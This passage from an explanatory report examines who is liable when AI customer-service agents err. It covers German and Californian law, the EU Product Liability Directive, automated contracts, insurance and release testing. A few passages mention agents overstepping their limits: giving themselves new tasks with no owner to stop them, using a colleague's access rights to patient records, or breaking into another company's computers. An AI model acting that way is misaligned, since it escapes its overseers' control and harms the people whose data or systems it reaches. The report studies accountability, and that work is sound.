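The publishers were not Google's customers, and they won no damages, only an order to stop, for which German law does not require fault. The reasoning still applies easily to a refund agent, because Google could at least say that it was summarising other people's pages, whereas a retailer's agent states the retailer's own policy on its behalf. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes German courts as converging on this view from different branches of law, including in a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's invented claim. The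 matter is not settled, however. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the Munich decision with one a Berlin court gave only days later.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. It applies to those who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

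If the customer who got a shock from the heater sued in California, the law would sort the retailer's arguments like this:

| The retailer's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent came up with the advice by itself | No |
| A faulty plug caused the shock, so she would have got it anyway | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that a refund agent would give safety advice | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
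| The provider had switched off a safety filter without telling anyone | Yes, as evidence of another company's fault |

California's ban on the autonomy defence probably changes few outcomes. When the state's Senate Judiciary Committee examined the bill, it knew of no case in which the defence had succeeded, and its example of a failed attempt was Air Canada's (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, but the final text expressly keeps the three kinds of evidence they were worried about.

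The foreseeability exception could partly restore the barred defence. A company can argue that nobody could have predicted what its model would do, which is close to arguing that the model acted on its own. Courts will have to distinguish between these arguments. The claim that an error was unforeseeable is weakest where the company's tests or complaints it received had already revealed the error, as they had for split deliveries.

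### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Product liability does not depend on fault either. The injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect. EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

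It covers three kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except to the defective product itself and to things people use only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless people use the data for professional purposes.

Purely financial loss does not qualify, so neither the customer with the boots nor Moffatt would have a claim. A customer might have a claim if a retailer's faulty software deleted her family photographs. Small claims also become easier because the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

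The Directive also helps claimants who can't inspect the software. Once they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can understand, so the company may have to explain its logs as well as hand them over. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

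The claim is mainly against the manufacturer, which includes a company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. A retailer that offers an agent under its own brand could therefore be liable. An agent launched before 9 December stays under the old rules until someone modifies it substantially, which counts as placing a new product on the market.

It is uncertain whether the Directive would cover the advice about the heater. Its recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the Court of Justice rejected a claim over a health tip in an Austrian newspaper, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court could treat the agent's answer the same way, or it could decide that software that produces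 dangerous answers is itself unsafe.

Member states have been slow to put the Directive into national law. In about August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), bringing the total to at least four of 27. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, Januschewsky found. The delay matters to claimants because a directive alone does not give one private party a claim against another. Until their country acts, claimants have to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

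### When an agent's promise binds the company

An agent can also promise a customer more than the company intended. Software can make a binding contract even if no employee knows about it. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents", programs that act without a person's review. A retailer therefore cannot refuse to honour a sale merely because nobody approved it. It also normally cannot rely on an internal limit, such as the refund agent's $200 cap, against a customer who had no reason to know of it.

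At least in common-law countries, whether a promise is binding can depend on when the agent makes it. If the agent offers half off a sofa and the customer then buys it, the discount is part of the bargain. If the agent promises a $25 voucher because a parcel has already arrived late, the customer gives nothing in return, and the promise is usually not binding unless she acts on it.

A company may also escape a contract that it made by mistake. In 2003 a Singapore website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The courts held the contracts void because the buyers had known that the price was wrong. German law is more favourable to sellers, who can cancel even if the buyer did not know of the mistake, though they may then have to pay the buyer's expenses. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let a seller cancel the sale of a laptop that its software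 had priced at €245 instead of €2,650.

The test of what the buyer knew is harder to apply when the buyer is a program, as in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off its market data, and its software began to close other customers' positions at whatever price was available. When B2C2's program lacked data, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. It sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

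Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 must have known it. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price as a safeguard and had not expected to exploit anybody's mistake, so the contracts stood. One of the five judges dissented, saying that any reasonable trader who had seen those prices would have recognised a fundamental mistake at once.

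The majority's method of examining the programmers' beliefs suits programs that always give the same output for the same input, as B2C2's did. A language model's offers do not follow from its code in this way, so a court can learn little about a particular deal from its programmers' beliefs. The court can avoid this problem by asking what an ordinary customer knew when she accepted the offer. She could not enforce the offer of a car for one dollar, but she could probably enforce a believable discount.

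Once customers use their own AI agents to bargain with the retailer's, it may happen that no person on either side sees the price. For such cases, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting proposes that a party cannot rely on what the other party's system did if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. This rule is close to the dissenting judge's approach in *Quoine*, and it seems easier to apply to language models than a test of what the programmer was thinking. But a model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

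### How far disclaimers help

Many companies put a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window. The warning would not help the company against the claim for the boots, because a customer who followed it and checked the returns policy would find that she was right.

A warning can matter more where the customer has to show that she reasonably relied on an answer. The strongest example involves a general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT, which falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because of the product's warnings about errors. The journalist had also checked the answer and not believed it. A retailer's customer is less able to check, since she is already asking the company that wrote the policy.

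Neither German court accepted the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. The Hamm court found no evidence that consumers generally distrust chatbots and thought that many trust a machine more than a person. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted them. Neither ruling settles how a court would treat a prominent warning, because the Munich court stressed that the overview contained none. A warning would probably help a business more against a claim for damages, where the customer's own carelessness can count, than against a consumer association's claim to stop a misleading practice.

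A specific notice is more likely to protect the retailer than a general one. If the agent tells a customer that a discount is valid only after an employee confirms it, she would struggle to claim that she relied on it before then. But the notice must appear with the offer, and the retailer must follow it in practice. In the EU, a clause in the small print may also be void as unfair. The EU's list of suspect terms includes those that limit a seller's duty to honour commitments made by its agents. The list was written in 1993 with human agents in mind, but a consumer's lawyer would certainly argue that it also applies to software. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

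### The dispute over who should be liable

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of the company that deploys it. The company would then be responsible for what the software tells customers, as it is for what an employee at the service desk tells them. The best argument for this rule is that if a company owed customers less when software misled them than when an employee did, it could reduce its liability by replacing the employee with software. The company also chooses the agent's tasks, limits and policy sources, and it profits from the savings. When the sums are small, customers can also use this rule without a lawyer.

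Others would make companies pay only if they were at fault, so careful testing could be a defence, as Sookman suggested for Air Canada. No company can make a language model free of errors, and the law has long treated honest, careful advice that turns out to be wrong more leniently than broken promises. If companies had to pay for every false statement their agents made to anyone, they might offer no advice at all. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the fault requirement but made fault easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

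A fault rule works badly for refunds, though. The customer would need evidence of how the retailer had tested its agent, and an hour of an expert's time could easily cost more than the boots. A retailer that wrongly refuses a refund also keeps money that belongs to the customer, and having been careful doesn't entitle it to keep the $140. The case for a fault rule is better where the company gained nothing from the error, as when a stranger happens to read wrong advice.

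A third group would hold the companies that develop the models responsible. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Act is a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer. Its supporters can argue that only the developer can retrain the model or test it across thousands of uses, while a small deployer can neither inspect it nor pay for serious harm. This argument is persuasive when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but much less so when it repeats a returns policy that the retailer mistyped. The developer cannot prevent that kind of error, so making it liable would mainly raise its prices.

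Businesses that want more room for innovation argue that an imperfect agent can be better than no service. If a shop's service desk closes at six, an agent can answer customers all night, and they may be better off with occasional wrong answers than with no answers. Large companies can absorb the cost of lawsuits over rare errors, but small ones may give up their agents. One compromise is to give some legal protection to companies that submit to outside checks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have presumed that a developer or deployer was not liable if a state-supervised private body had certified its AI, although plaintiffs could have rebutted the presumption. This protection would go too far for refunds, because a certificate for the agent is no evidence that it read one customer's delivery date correctly. The retailer can protect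 itself more cheaply by paying the refunds its own policy promises.

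## Dividing responsibility among provider, deployer and staff

The customer with the boots can take her claim to the retailer, but many people contributed to the refusal. The provider supplied a model that sometimes counts from the wrong date. An engineer connected it to an order lookup that returns two delivery dates. Ruth Keller, the head of returns, approved a policy that allows returns for "30 days from delivery" but doesn't mention split orders. Somebody launched the agent even though its file listed the fault, and somebody else decided that refusals needed no approval, perhaps to save on staff. None of them chose to refuse this customer, but someone still has to fix the fault and cover the cost from their budget.

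When several people contribute to a harm, it becomes hard to say who is responsible, and each can point to the others. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) calls this the problem of many hands. The number of contributors does not reduce each one's responsibility, but it makes it easier for all of them to stay silent. A well-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, the manufacturer had left out mechanical safeguards that earlier models had, and operators had got used to overriding frequent error messages.

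### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. In his view, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. For an ordinary product, the instructions divide responsibility between manufacturer and user. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thought this division fails for machines that learn while they operate, because neither side can predict what they will do. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could argue that it isn't responsible because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

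A refund agent only partly fits this argument. Its model does not normally learn while it serves customers, and people decide when to change the model, the prompt or the policy. Nobody can predict which customers will get a wrong answer, but the retailer knew from its tests to expect about 20 a day, and it knew that split deliveries were a weak point. Whoever accepted those errors had both the knowledge and the choice that Matthias requires for responsibility.

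The main reply to Matthias is that people chose the machine's permissions, tested it and decided to use it. Wood (2024) makes this point about autonomous weapons, arguing that some person is almost always responsible for the decision to deploy them. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, reviews another reply, that societies already hold people responsible for things they could not control. Strict liability works this way, and some philosophers think engineers have a professional duty to answer for what they build. Even Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

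The replies leave a small gap, because perhaps nobody deserves blame for an error so unusual that careful testing would not have revealed it. The retailer would still owe the customer her $140.

### The Accountability Horizon

A more recent argument uses mathematics. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that under certain assumptions nobody can fairly divide responsibility among individuals once AI agents are autonomous enough. They set four conditions for a fair division:

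- Only those who helped to cause an outcome have a share of the responsibility.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to feedback loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. Each AI agent gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two gives the agent's autonomy, and Λ is the lowest autonomy in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that for some outcomes, which only members of the loop can affect, no member can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop with *n* members, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than 100% whenever

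Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. In a loop of two with Λ at 0.6, the shares of responsibility add up to at most 80%, so at least 20% is assigned to nobody. Better logs help only if they make the agent less independent of its supervisor.

The proof also assumes that the loop settles into a stable state and that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would do and what it would do alone. The researchers checked the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems. This shows that the mathematics is consistent, but not that any real system crosses the threshold. One of their invented examples, a group of eight trading agents, reaches only 0.62 in a loop of three.

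A refund agent is probably far below the threshold. Its conversation with a customer could count as a loop of two, so the threshold would be 0.5. The paper defines the first score as the share of an agent's actions that the supervisor would not approve. If the retailer would approve 99% of the refund agent's decisions, this score is about 0.01, and the product of the two scores cannot be higher. Elsewhere the paper uses the first score to measure how much the agent's own policy weighs in its choices, and an agent that works alone might then score much higher. The second score should still be low, because the agent relies on order records and a returns policy that the retailer can also read.

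The condition on foresight is also questionable. Under it, a manager who launches an agent knowing that 1% of its decisions will be wrong could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for any one error. But if the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, the manager can be practically certain that some customers will get a wrong decision, and it seems reasonable to hold the manager fully responsible for accepting that.

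Above all, the theorem concerns individuals' shares of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Customers and courts already treat a company as such a group, so the retailer cannot use the theorem as an excuse towards the customer. The theorem might still matter for systems in which agents from several companies make decisions together.

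### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame the employee who was nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this employee to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on a person who had little control over the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators inferred from misleading readings that there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the accident, yet newspapers mostly reported "human error".

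Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers.

Experiments suggest that people blame an AI colleague less than a human one. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave 1,801 people stories about mistakes by a bank's two-member lending team, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. The stories did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. They did so even when they had to imagine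 being that employee. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has less freedom to decide.

That belief is often correct, so the extra responsibility can be fair, but it is unfair when the employee had no real chance to prevent the error. Reviewers miss many errors even in good conditions, but a retailer could still tell the customer that "a member of staff checked the decision".

A person should answer only for what they had the information, time and authority to change. If an employee had confirmed the refusal of the boots, for example, they would be responsible for that decision only if they had all three.

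| The employee's situation | What was missing | Who answers for the missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the agent's conclusion | Information | The manager who approved the review screen |
| Had to check 60 cases an hour | Time | The manager who set the quota |
| Noticed the error but could not overrule the agent | Authority | The manager who withheld the power to overrule |
| Saw both delivery dates, had five minutes and could overrule | Nothing | The employee |

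In the third case, the employee should still report the error. The rule could also tempt managers to stay ignorant, so it needs an added condition that people cannot plead ignorance of something their job includes finding out. For example, a monitoring manager who never opens the error reports cannot use this excuse, because the information was available.

Answering for an error mostly means explaining it and helping to fix it. If the retailer punishes staff for every honest mistake, they will learn to hide their mistakes.

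### Who owns what at the retailer

The rule works only if the people responsible for each part of the agent have enough control over that part. The retailer should therefore name one owner for each part before launch. If a committee owns the policy text, each member may assume that another has checked it.

| Area | Owner | Errors they answer for | Power they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Ruth Keller, head of returns | A rule that is wrong or unclear | Correct the text the same day |
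| Model choice | Daniel Osei, head of engineering | A model that did badly in the retailer's own tests | Reject or replace the model |
| Permissions | Marta Lindqvist, payments manager | An agent that can pay or see more than it needs to | Remove tools and lower limits |
| Release | Colin Baird, product manager | A version launched with a serious known fault | Delay or withdraw a version |
| Monitoring | Ines Rocha, quality manager | A run of wrong refusals that nobody noticed | Order extra checks and suspend refunds |
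| Escalation staffing | Graham Pike, service manager | Customers who cannot reach a person | Schedule and hire staff |
| Redress | Helen Doyle, head of complaints | Affected customers who hear nothing | Pay customers and write to them |

Keller remains the agent's overall owner, who explains its decisions to outsiders and settles disputes among the other six. A small company can make one person responsible for several areas, but the person who releases new versions should not also monitor them, because that person would be looking for evidence against their own decisions.

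In the boots case, Baird answers for launching the agent with a known fault, and Keller answers for the unclear policy. Osei may also have to explain why he chose that model. If Baird had asked for a delay and a director had overruled him, the director would answer for the launch instead.

The same applies to budgets. If Pike asks for the nine employees he needs to keep waits short and the finance director funds only six, the finance director is responsible for the long waits. The retailer should record such decisions when it makes them, since people remember them differently after a complaint.

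Each area must also still have an owner when staff change. When an owner leaves or moves to another job, the owner's manager takes over the area until a named successor signs for it. If nobody has signed after 14 days, the retailer suspends the part of the agent that depends on that area. The departing owner leaves a list of open faults and recent decisions. The successor is responsible for listed faults from the first day, and for hidden ones only after having time to find them.

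Companies often do not know which AI agents they have. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in companies that were rapidly adding agents. Simple tools let employees without technical training build their own agents, and some companies had thousands that nobody monitored. The specialists worried that agents might keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear owner to stop them. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a deployer to oversee every agent and every decision.

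Agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. One healthcare specialist explained that an employee without access to patients' records could get it by using a colleague's agent. When the creator leaves, closing their account might stop the agent, but keeping it open leaves the old access rights in place. An agent should therefore have its own account with only the access it needs.

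The specialists recommended a register of all agents and their owners, and a card for each agent that names its owner, tools and level of autonomy. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Ten interviews also cannot show how common these failures are. Still, a register requires few resources, and the responsibility table does not help with an agent that nobody has listed.

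Lindqvist also has to consider how permissions combine. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) suggest asking which tools the agent needs, which data it may use, and whether the two together stay within its task. Reading customers' payment histories and offering payment plans may each seem harmless, but an agent that can do both might start to judge who is creditworthy.

### Contracts with the provider

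The retailer can try to recover some of its losses from the provider, but this depends mostly on their contract. Cooper and colleagues list "ownership without liability" among Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability: software companies own their products but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for them. A retailer that accepts a provider's standard terms may find that it bears nearly every loss itself. If it can negotiate, five clauses matter most:

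| Clause | What it does | What the retailer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The provider promises something about the product and owes compensation if it is untrue | Specific promises, such as that the agent uses the delivery date of the returned item |
| Indemnity | The provider repays what the retailer has to pay to others | Cover for customers' claims and legal costs when the provider's product caused the error |
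| Liability cap | Limits the total that the provider must pay | A higher cap for injuries and data leaks |
| Access to logs | Gives the retailer the records held by the provider | Complete traces, including inputs and model releases, for as long as disputes may last |
| Notice of changes | The provider announces changes in advance | 30 days' notice and continued access to the old release |

A general promise of accuracy protects the retailer less than it seems to. If the provider guarantees that 99% of decisions will be right, the refund agent's 20 daily errors all fall within the guarantee, and the retailer gets no compensation for them.

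The liability cap in a contract can matter more than the provider's promises. Suppose the agent makes 12 errors a day on split deliveries, each costing the retailer $60, and the retailer does not fix the fault for a year. The loss is 12 × $60 × 365 = $262,800. If the retailer pays the provider $10,000 a month and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most $120,000. It would probably get less, because part of the $60 may be lost future sales, which suppliers' contracts often exclude. The provider could also point out that the retailer knew about the fault and kept the agent running.

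To recover any of its losses, the retailer has to show which side caused the error. A trace can provide the evidence, but only if the provider has kept its part and is required to hand it over. As a rule, each side should pay for the errors it can prevent more cheaply than the other. The retailer should pay for errors caused by a mistyped policy, and the provider should pay for those caused by replacing a model without warning.

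Providers should give notice of improvements too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before an operation and another uses the ratings to decide when to raise an alarm. If the first system's supplier makes it more accurate, the second may perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because its makers tested it with the old ratings. Similarly, a better model could produce different confidence scores, so that the retailer's 90% escalation threshold no longer works as intended.

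None of these clauses affects the customer's claim against the retailer. An indemnity also depends on the provider's ability to pay, so one from a start-up with little money may be worth nothing after a serious accident.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can also take on a provider's legal duties without meaning to. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act:

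| What the deployer does | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market | It buys a credit-scoring agent and offers it under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | It adds a new source of personal data that the original assessment did not cover |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | It lets the refund agent decide who can afford to pay in instalments |

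None of these applies to the refund agent while it only handles refunds. If the retailer adds instalment decisions, the retailer becomes the system's provider in place of the original one. The original provider must then help the retailer, including by giving it technical access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. Such a restriction could cost the retailer more than the liability cap.

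A provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with companies that supply its models, tools or other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, which would help smaller companies that cannot negotiate with a large AI developer.

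A change generally does not count as substantial if the first provider planned for it in its original assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broad to make that assessment. He also describes unclear cases, such as a company that uses the supplier's settings to change how a recruitment system weighs applicants' qualities. A buyer should ask for a list of the changes the assessment covers.

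Changes of purpose can be just as unclear. A company that builds a tool to rank job applicants with a general-purpose system becomes a provider. It is less certain what happens if staff use a general assistant to summarise applicants' CVs but rank the applicants themselves. Schnurr adds that Article 25 is poorly suited to agents that take up a high-risk task by themselves, since the rule assumes that somebody changed the purpose. The European Commission may clarify this in its guidelines. Until then, the retailer can reduce the risk by giving the refund agent no tools or data for credit decisions. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared.)

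### What insurance covers

Insurance can pay for losses that neither the retailer nor the provider could easily bear, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Most businesses have general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and certain other claims, such as defamation. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The form CG 40 47 excludes all three kinds of claim if they arise from generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, excludes only defamation and similar claims.

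These exclusions do not affect the refund for the boots, because general liability insurance does not normally cover a refund that the retailer owes under its own refund policy. They would matter for the customer who got a shock after following the agent's advice about the heater. If the retailer's insurance includes CG 40 47, the retailer might have to pay for her injury itself.

Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions insurance, can cover financial losses caused by wrong advice or poor service, but some insurers have drafted exclusions here too. The American insurer W. R. Berkley, for instance, has written one for almost any use of AI.

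Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by faulty AI tools, including chatbots. It pays if the AI performs worse than the insurer initially expected, for example if the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy could help if an update made the refund agent much less accurate. It would not pay for the usual 20 errors a day, because both sides expected them when they signed.

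The retailer should reread its insurance policies at each renewal and ask the insurer in writing whether they cover what the agent tells customers and what it does with their money. It should also check the deductible, the part of each loss it must pay itself. The 180 wrong refusals caused by the mistyped return period cost at most $10,800 in total, which could easily be less than the deductible.

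## How accountability affects the speed of product changes

Every week, product manager Colin Baird decides whether a new version of the retailer's refund agent can go live. Each test, signature and record takes time, and a company under pressure to improve its service may be tempted to skip them. The time required depends on what has changed and how the company checks it.

### What changes from week to week

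| What changes | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Keep replies under 80 words | Product team |
| Policy text | Extend the return period over Christmas | Returns team |
| Tools | The order lookup also returns the courier's name | Engineers |
| Model | Move to a newer release | Head of engineering, or the provider |

In ordinary software, a programmer can rewrite the greeting and be fairly sure that the return-period check still works, because the two are separate pieces of code. But an AI agent's model processes the whole prompt, the policy text and the conversation together, so any sentence can affect any decision. An instruction to keep replies short might lead the agent to stop asking which parcel a customer means. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift one model's accuracy on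 a task by up to 76 percentage points. Current models are much more capable, but the retailer still can't tell from the length of an edit how much it will change the agent's behavior.

### What accountability costs

Accountability adds four kinds of cost, which fall due at different times:

| Cost | Once | On every release | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent's file | An update to the file | None |
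| Approval | Agreement on who approves what | The wait for a decision | None |
| Testing | A set of cases with known correct answers | Running the cases and replacing outdated ones | None |
| Staff | Training | A briefing on the change | $600 for 100 reviews and $3,000 for 500 handovers |

Staff are by far the largest expense, at more than $1.3 million a year, but they don't delay releases. Approval costs little but can delay them. It may take a manager only 15 minutes, but if a board meets every two weeks, a finished change waits a week on average.

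Waiting for approval also delays repairs. A new date calculation that prevented all 12 daily errors on split deliveries would save the retailer $720 a day, so a week's wait would cost $5,040. During that week, customers would keep getting wrong refusals even though an engineer had already written the fix.

### How many conversations a test needs

As with reviewers' checks, if the agent makes no errors in *n* test conversations, the retailer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because an agent with error rate *p* completes all *n* without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 conversations without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%.

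This rule suits errors that should almost never happen, such as paying the wrong person, but it is a poor test of ordinary accuracy. The current refund agent is wrong 1% of the time, so it has only a 5% chance of handling 300 conversations without an error (0.99³⁰⁰). Requiring a perfect score would therefore block nearly every version that is as accurate as the current one.

For ordinary errors, the retailer needs to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. A common approximation for the number of conversations needed in each group is

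n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the average of the two error rates and *d* is the difference between them. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With 2,000 conversations a day split evenly between the versions, the test takes this long:

| Rise in the error rate | Conversations in each group | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 1.5% | 7,900 | 8 days |
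| From 1% to 2% | 2,400 | 2 to 3 days |
| From 1% to 5% | 290 | 7 hours |

If an agent changes every week, the version being tested would be replaced before the test in the first row ended. The test is also too expensive, because somebody has to judge whether the agent handled each conversation correctly. At $6 a check, reviewing 15,800 conversations costs $94,800, while a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5% costs the retailer only $4,200 a week. If reviewers catch 44% of the errors, each group has to grow to about 18,000 conversations.

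Running both versions on the same past cases, for which staff have already established the correct answers, takes much less work. Only the cases where the results differ matter for the comparison. If the new version gets eight cases wrong that the old one got right, and corrects one, it is probably worse, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. If each case takes a minute and 100 run at once, 1,000 cases take ten minutes.

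Replays have limits too. Some results will change by chance, and the recordings contain no customer replies to questions that only the new version asks. When the returns policy changes, staff must also correct the answers it affects.

Several small declines are harder to notice than one large one. Ten weekly releases that each add 0.1 percentage points to the error rate would double it from 1% to 2%, but detecting any one of those increases in live traffic would take about 166,000 conversations in each group. The retailer should therefore compare each new version with one from several months ago as well as with last week's.

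### Success on every attempt

An average error rate doesn't show whether the agent would treat the same request the same way twice. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, introduced a measure for this in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its pass^k on that task is *p*ᵏ, and the benchmark averages this over all tasks. With *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate for one task is

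C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Seven successes in ten runs give a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29%.

In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts (pass^8). Models have improved greatly since then. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 89% of retail tasks and 98% of telecom tasks on a single attempt at the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. An agent with an 89% chance of success on every retail task would have a pass^8 of only 39% (0.89⁸), while one that always succeeded at 89% of the tasks and always failed the others would have a pass^8 of 89%. A retailer that wants to know which case is closer to the agent's actual performance has to ask for results from repeated runs or do its own.

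A higher pass^k isn't always better for customers. Two refund agents could each be right 99% of the time:

| Agent | pass^8 | If a wrongly refused customer asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Gets every request wrong 1% of the time | 92% | She will almost certainly get her refund |
| Always gets the same 1% of requests wrong | 99% | She will get the same refusal |

The second agent's errors are easier to find in tests and fix, but until someone fixes them, they all affect the same kinds of customer. Before a release, the retailer should therefore check both the score and which cases fail repeatedly.

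### Outside approval and failed changes

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google Cloud programme that surveys technology workers. According to its *Streamlining change approval*, DORA's 2019 research found that approval by an outside board or senior manager slowed companies' releases. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also led companies to release changes in larger, less frequent batches, which failed more often.

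Three researchers connected with the programme came to a similar conclusion in an earlier book, *Accelerate* (2018). They call outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

That conclusion is too strong for a refund agent. DORA counts a change as failed if it needs immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. Unlike a crashed payment system, an agent that refuses 18 valid refunds a day may not be counted, because nobody intervenes until somebody notices. The findings are also correlations. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval boards, which could hide a benefit of the boards.

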